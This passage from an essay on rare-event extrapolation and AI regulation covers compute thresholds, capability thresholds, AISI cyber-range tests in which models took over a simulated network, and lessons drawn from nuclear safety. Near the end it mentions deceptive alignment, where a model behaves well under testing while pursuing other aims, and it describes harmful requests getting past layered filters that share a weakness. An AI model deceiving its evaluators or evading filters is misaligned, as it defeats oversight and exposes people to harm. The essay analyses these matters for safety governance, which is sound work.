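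Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds 100 times per million miles, and the fitted scale is 0.2 seconds. The predicted crash rate then depends almost entirely on the shape parameter *ξ*:

| Shape parameter *ξ* | Predicted crashes |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | None, because the time never falls below 0.5 seconds |
| 0 | One per 18 million miles |
| 0.2 | One per million miles |

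The extrapolation also assumes that a crash is a slightly more extreme version of a near miss. This is reasonable for crashes in which the car brakes slightly too late. But a car whose sensors miss a pedestrian does not brake at all, and a record of late braking contains little information about how often that happens.

Time to collision is only a rough measure of danger, so Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, train a model to estimate the probability that a situation will soon end in failure. The difficulty, which they call the curse of rarity, is that harmless situations outnumber dangerous ones by more than 10,000 to one, so a model that labels everything safe is right over 99.99% of the time. Their method first filters out obviously safe situations, then trains a classifier on the harder ones,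 and finally refines its probabilities using only sequences that end in failure. It was better than older methods at avoiding both missed dangers and false alarms, but they tested it only on simulations of a moon lander and a two-legged walker.

Engineers can also make failures more frequent in a simulation and then weight the results to correct for this. Researchers use the same method, called importance sampling, on language models. Without it, estimating a failure probability of one in 100 million to within about 10% requires about ten billion runs. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) applies importance sampling to neural networks. Because many networks are piecewise linear, an optimisation program can search for the most probable input that makes the network fail, and the simulation then samples around that input. Inputs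 that cause failure may lie in several separate regions, so the program keeps searching until it has covered them all.

The result still depends on the assumed distribution of inputs, which in the method is a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. Suppose a car fails when another driver brakes more than five standard deviations harder than average. Under a normal distribution, the chance is about one in 3.5 million. Under a Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail, it is about 1,500 times higher for the same standard deviation. A simulation can calculate either probability precisely, but engineers need data from real roads to decide which tail is right.

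### Physical constraints and simulated extremes

An engineer who knows that wind force grows with the square of the wind's speed needs to fit only one constant, and the fitted formula gives the correct force at speed 10. Physical knowledge helps like this as long as the law holds beyond the data. Zhang and colleagues recommend hybrid weather models, in which networks replace only parts of a physical simulation, and networks trained with physical equations as constraints.

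The constraint must also address the actual error. In a tropical cyclone, the pressure force that pulls air inwards roughly balances the effects that push it outwards:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

Here *V* is the wind speed, *r* the distance from the centre, *Z* the height of a surface of constant pressure, *g* the acceleration of gravity and *f* the effect of the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre. The full version did so too but still forecast strong storms, so the imbalance doesn't explain why the depleted version failed. Enforcing the balance might not have helped, because a weak cyclone can satisfy the equation as well as a strong one. In the newer models, Chalumeau and colleagues found that wind and pressure varied together much as in the reference data after adjusting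 for differences in overall intensity, even though the peak winds were too weak.

A more direct remedy is to add the missing extremes to the training data. Physics-based models can generate large numbers of plausible storms and heatwaves more extreme than any on record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from real storms instead. They made small changes to the initial conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until their weather model produced a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012. The simulated storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They obtained similar results for four other hurricanes. Such storms are useful training data only if the model simulates storms of that strength realistically, and there are no observations to check this against. Sun and Hassanzadeh propose a feedback loop in which learned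 and physics-based models work together on rare events, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

### Tail models and unfamiliar inputs

Extreme value theory replaces a network's arbitrary behaviour beyond the data with an explicit assumption about the tail of the distribution. The review by Engelke and colleagues, from May 2026, covers two uses of it in prediction. The first is predicting extreme outcomes under ordinary conditions. A network predicts a level that the outcome exceeds, say, one time in 20, and other learned functions predict the scale and shape of the tail above that level from the same inputs. The usual tail formula then extends the estimate to a level exceeded, say, one time in 2,000, so the network only has to interpolate between familiar conditions.

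The other use is for extreme inputs. One method rescales both input and outcome to follow the same standard distribution. For many kinds of data, the median outcome is then nearly linear in the input when the input is large, so the method can extend a straight line. This line has a theoretical basis, unlike the one that a network happens to produce. The error is controlled only up to a limit that depends on the sample size.

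Generative models, which produce artificial data, need a similar correction. Some transform random noise into realistic samples, and if the noise is normally distributed, the samples have light tails even when the real data have heavy tails. Heavy-tailed noise helps with single variables but does not ensure that several variables become extreme together as often as they do in the real data.

All of these methods, like the tail fits of flood engineers, work only if future extremes come from the same distribution as past ones. They do not protect against distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. A warmer climate or a new city can cause such a shift.

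A system can instead detect unfamiliar inputs and decline to answer. Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, do this by measuring how far a new image lies from the nearest training images in an image classifier's internal representation. They use extreme value theory to calculate the probability that a genuine member of the class would lie at least that far away, and the classifier abstains if the probability is too low. They also prove that, with high probability, the classifier abstains on a deliberately altered image unless the change exceeds a minimum size. The proof assumes that small changes to the image cause only limited changes in the representation, and it guarantees nothing unless the classes are far enough apart. There is no agreed definition of an unfamiliar input, so a detector that works on standard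 test images may still accept others that an expert would reject.

Half of the forecasts in the FourCastNet experiment started a day before the cyclone became stronger than those in the training data, so a detector that checked only the input would have found nothing unusual. To catch such cases, a detector would have to monitor the forecast as it develops, but it would still miss a forecast that wrongly levels off at a familiar strength.

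Abstaining also requires a safe alternative. A weather service can use its physics-based forecast, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues want both kinds of model to run in parallel. A car at motorway speed has to keep driving until it can stop safely, so it needs a fallback that works in the same unfamiliar conditions.

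## Fixed thresholds and test results in rules for AI

Nuclear regulators can ask an operator for a hazard curve, but nobody can yet draw one for the harm an AI model might do. Lawmakers and AI companies therefore base their rules on something they can measure, such as the amount of computation used in training or test scores. Each rule depends on an assumed relation between the measured quantity and the harm. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

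### The European Union's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" extra duties to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

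A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a biology model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

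The rule needs to assume only that models above the threshold are generally riskier than models below it, not that risk is proportional to compute. This assumption is partly supported by scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls along a nearly straight line on a log-log plot as training compute grows. But no comparable line connects prediction error to danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some researchers consider even the scaling laws a weak basis for regulation, because they are observed patterns rather than laws of nature. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the AI researcher Sara Hooker's view that the relation between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. It also notes that the Act's threshold does not count the compute a model uses after training to respond to users' requests.

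The threshold also stays fixed while the most advanced models keep changing. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in three years, so a model that led the field in 2023 would now have less than 2% of a leading model's training compute, yet a fixed threshold could still include it. Developers also learn to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement halves every year. After three years, a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP could do what once took 10²⁵, and the threshold would not cover it even though it was as capable as the models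 lawmakers had in mind.

The Commission can change the threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, still lists the threshold at 10²⁵.

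The figures also come from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check them, so regulators depend on the company about as much as Japan's regulators did at Hamaoka.

### How large a buffer to leave

Proposals for international limits on AI training include a buffer similar to an engineer's safety factor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify amounts of training compute. One of the four would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, another would set the limit at 10²⁵, and the other two at 10²⁷. Three of the four also set a lower level, a hundredth of the limit, at which licensing or monitoring begins.

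At a doubling every six months, leading developers would cross a hundredfold buffer in about 3.3 years, which seems long enough for regulators to react. But the absolute limits differ by a factor of 1,000, or about five years of growth, so the disagreement about where the danger begins is ten times larger than the buffers.

AI companies define their own thresholds by what a model can do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. These abilities are more closely tied to the harm than a count of arithmetic steps is, but developers can measure them only once they have a model to test. Using such a threshold also assumes that the tests bring out everything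 the model can do.

The definition contains no numerical buffer. OpenAI's margin comes from acting before it has proof that a model has reached the Critical level. In an early assessment of its Astra model, the company wrote that it could not rule out that level, and it stepped up tests of its safeguards and security. Such a margin is useful only if a model's abilities do not jump from clearly below the level to well above it between assessments.

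### From no successes to nothing but successes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an example of such a jump on 1 December 2026. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The head of AISI wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

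GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs. By the calculation behind the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 24%, but it is very unlikely to be higher. Any warning level between a few per cent and about 70% would have given no warning, because no tested model scored in that range.

A graded test of the same two models gives a different picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests the security risks of AI, gives their success rates on several sets of tasks:

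| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated network | 0% | 100% |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Most of Irregular's scores roughly doubled, a large gain but one that a buffer could have covered. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so human ratings of difficulty may be a poor guide to what a model can do. A test that used only the elite tasks would have shown no progress.

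AISI ran its tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The result therefore measures capability rather than the risk from public use. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical. Constantin notes that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model in November. Protection against misuse therefore now depends heavily on the safeguards that AISI had disabled.

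To forecast progress, AISI had also estimated the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it calculated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Newer models then outpaced the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A constant doubling time makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and here the straight line was the dangerous model because it underestimated progress.

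### Whether sudden gains are real

Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in large language models. On tasks that test these abilities, models do no better than guessing up to some size, and then performance rises steeply. If this is right, nobody can forecast these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might be a mirage created by the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that scores such as exact match give no credit for an almost correct answer, so they jump even when the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

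Suppose an attack requires a model to complete 32 steps in a row, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the first failure ends the run. The chance of completing the whole attack is then $p^{32}$.

| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

In April 2026, AISI used an easier network with 32 steps. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. There were fewer complete runs than the simple model predicts, perhaps because the later steps are harder, but the pattern is similar. Mythos Preview completed 38% more steps on average, while the share of attempts that completed the attack rose from zero to 30%.

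Even if Schaeffer is right, the jump can do harm. The owner of a network cares mainly about whether an attacker takes it over, so the all-or-nothing score is the right measure here. The water at Fukushima Daiichi also rose smoothly, but the damage jumped when the water reached 10 m. The average number of steps completed is more useful as an early warning, because it rises before the first complete success. But a regulator who uses it to set an alarm has to know what level is dangerous.

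Some jumps may remain whatever the metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a reply by Du and colleagues, who plotted abilities against a model's prediction error in training instead of its size. They found that certain abilities appear only once the error falls below a tipping point, even with smoother metrics. If so, a score that gives partial credit would not provide early warning. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that other researchers attribute the apparent jumps to a predictable improvement in how well larger models learn from examples in a prompt. The right explanation probably differs from task to task. A developer who has to choose a buffer before knowing which one applies should allow for a jump, since on either account complete successes can go from rare to routine between two models.

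### Nuclear practices that researchers recommend for AI

Some researchers want to borrow from nuclear safety instead of relying on a single threshold. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. Most concern weapons, treaties or the early history of the technology, but a newer group looks at the regulation of power plants. One of this group's central ideas is "affirmative safety", under which a developer may not proceed without demonstrating that certain risks stay below limits set in advance.

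*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the project's board set limits for AI comparable to the US limit for large core meltdowns, which is less than one in 10,000 years. A numerical limit makes a safety claim testable in principle. However, a risk calculation covers only the accidents that analysts include, and TEPCO's calculation left out tsunamis.

Developers would present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. They say developers typically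 use an AI safety case to argue, at release, that tests have found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. In their view, a proper AI safety case would start before training, cover choices such as what data to use, and continue until the developer retires the model.

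They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company uses a safety case to approve what it has already decided. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which considers nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, also warns of superficial compliance with fixed procedures.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that regulators read each safety case alongside a "risk case", in which independent experts set out how the system could cause harm. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence examined risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. The Fukushima study supports the report's suggestion, though, because an expert whose job was to argue that the plant would flood would have started with a larger earthquake than the one in the JSCE manual.

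Several works that Hatz reviews call for a single external body to oversee AI developers, with its own expertise and access throughout development. Some recommend leaving audits of management and security to private firms and reserving tests of dangerous capabilities for public bodies. The EU has so far concentrated on roles inside the company. Under its Code of Practice, providers are to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Following the Code does not give a provider the legal presumption of compliance that following official technical standards would. The Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

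The International AI Safety Report also recommends defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection. As with the generators at Fukushima, a shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit. If three filters each independently miss one harmful request in ten, one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if one harmful request in 100 uses a trick that defeats every filter, about one in 91 gets through. Filters built from similar language models may well share such a weakness, and attackers deliberately look for it.

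### What the nuclear analogy lacks

Nuclear engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail, and seismologists have centuries of earthquake records, though these are incomplete. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. Nuclear engineers also have little direct evidence about the worst accidents, but they can partly make up for this with physics. Plate motion, for example, limits how much energy earthquakes can release. Nobody knows of a similar limit on what the next AI model will be able to do or how people will misuse it.

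AI systems also change quickly. A reactor's design stays much the same for decades, so its safety case can improve as experience accumulates. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a successor before AISI had published its results. A safety case for one version is only partial evidence about the next. Hatz adds that regulators may not agree on what counts as safe. A model that does many jobs can cause many kinds of harm, whereas damage to a reactor core is a definite event.

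Testing is also less reliable if the model can recognise a test, because a model, unlike a sea wall, may behave differently when it is being tested. The case study by Feakins and colleagues includes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under evaluation while pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. A thousand tests without a failure would then be evidence only about how the model behaves during tests.

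Some supporters of the nuclear approach accept part of this. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls for strict affirmative safety, but acknowledges that a full safety case is not yet possible for models much more advanced than today's. Taken literally, this requirement would stop the development of those models until the science improves. In the nuclear field, *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) expresses doubt that traditional safety cases can give the certainty that nuclear uses of AI would require.

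Hatz replies that comparing the two fields can be useful even where they differ, because it can show that a nuclear rule would fail for AI. This is a good argument for studying nuclear history, but a weaker one for copying the numerical limits in nuclear rules.

### Crude thresholds as a trigger

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly agree that compute is a poor measure of risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the thresholds imprecise but simple, and says their purpose is to select models for closer scrutiny. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds them most useful as an initial metric, followed by further evaluation.

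A compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when no model exists to test. It also spares smaller training runs the regulatory burden, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that capability tests should not replace compute as the main threshold, because no set of tests covers every risk. It proposes that a panel of experts revise the threshold regularly to keep up with more efficient training.

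When a threshold only triggers an assessment, it is worse to miss a dangerous model than to catch a harmless one. The developer of the harmless model loses some time and money, but the dangerous model may never be assessed unless somebody draws the Commission's attention to it, as the paper on ESM3 tries to do. The threshold should therefore be low enough to catch some harmless models. Doubling TEPCO's tsunami height would have been a useful rule for the same reason.

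The assessment that follows must then measure something other than compute, and its tests need to be hard enough that models do not get perfect scores. When every run succeeds, a test cannot distinguish a model that barely passes from one that is far stronger, and the next model will also get a perfect score. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time the institute tested them on it.
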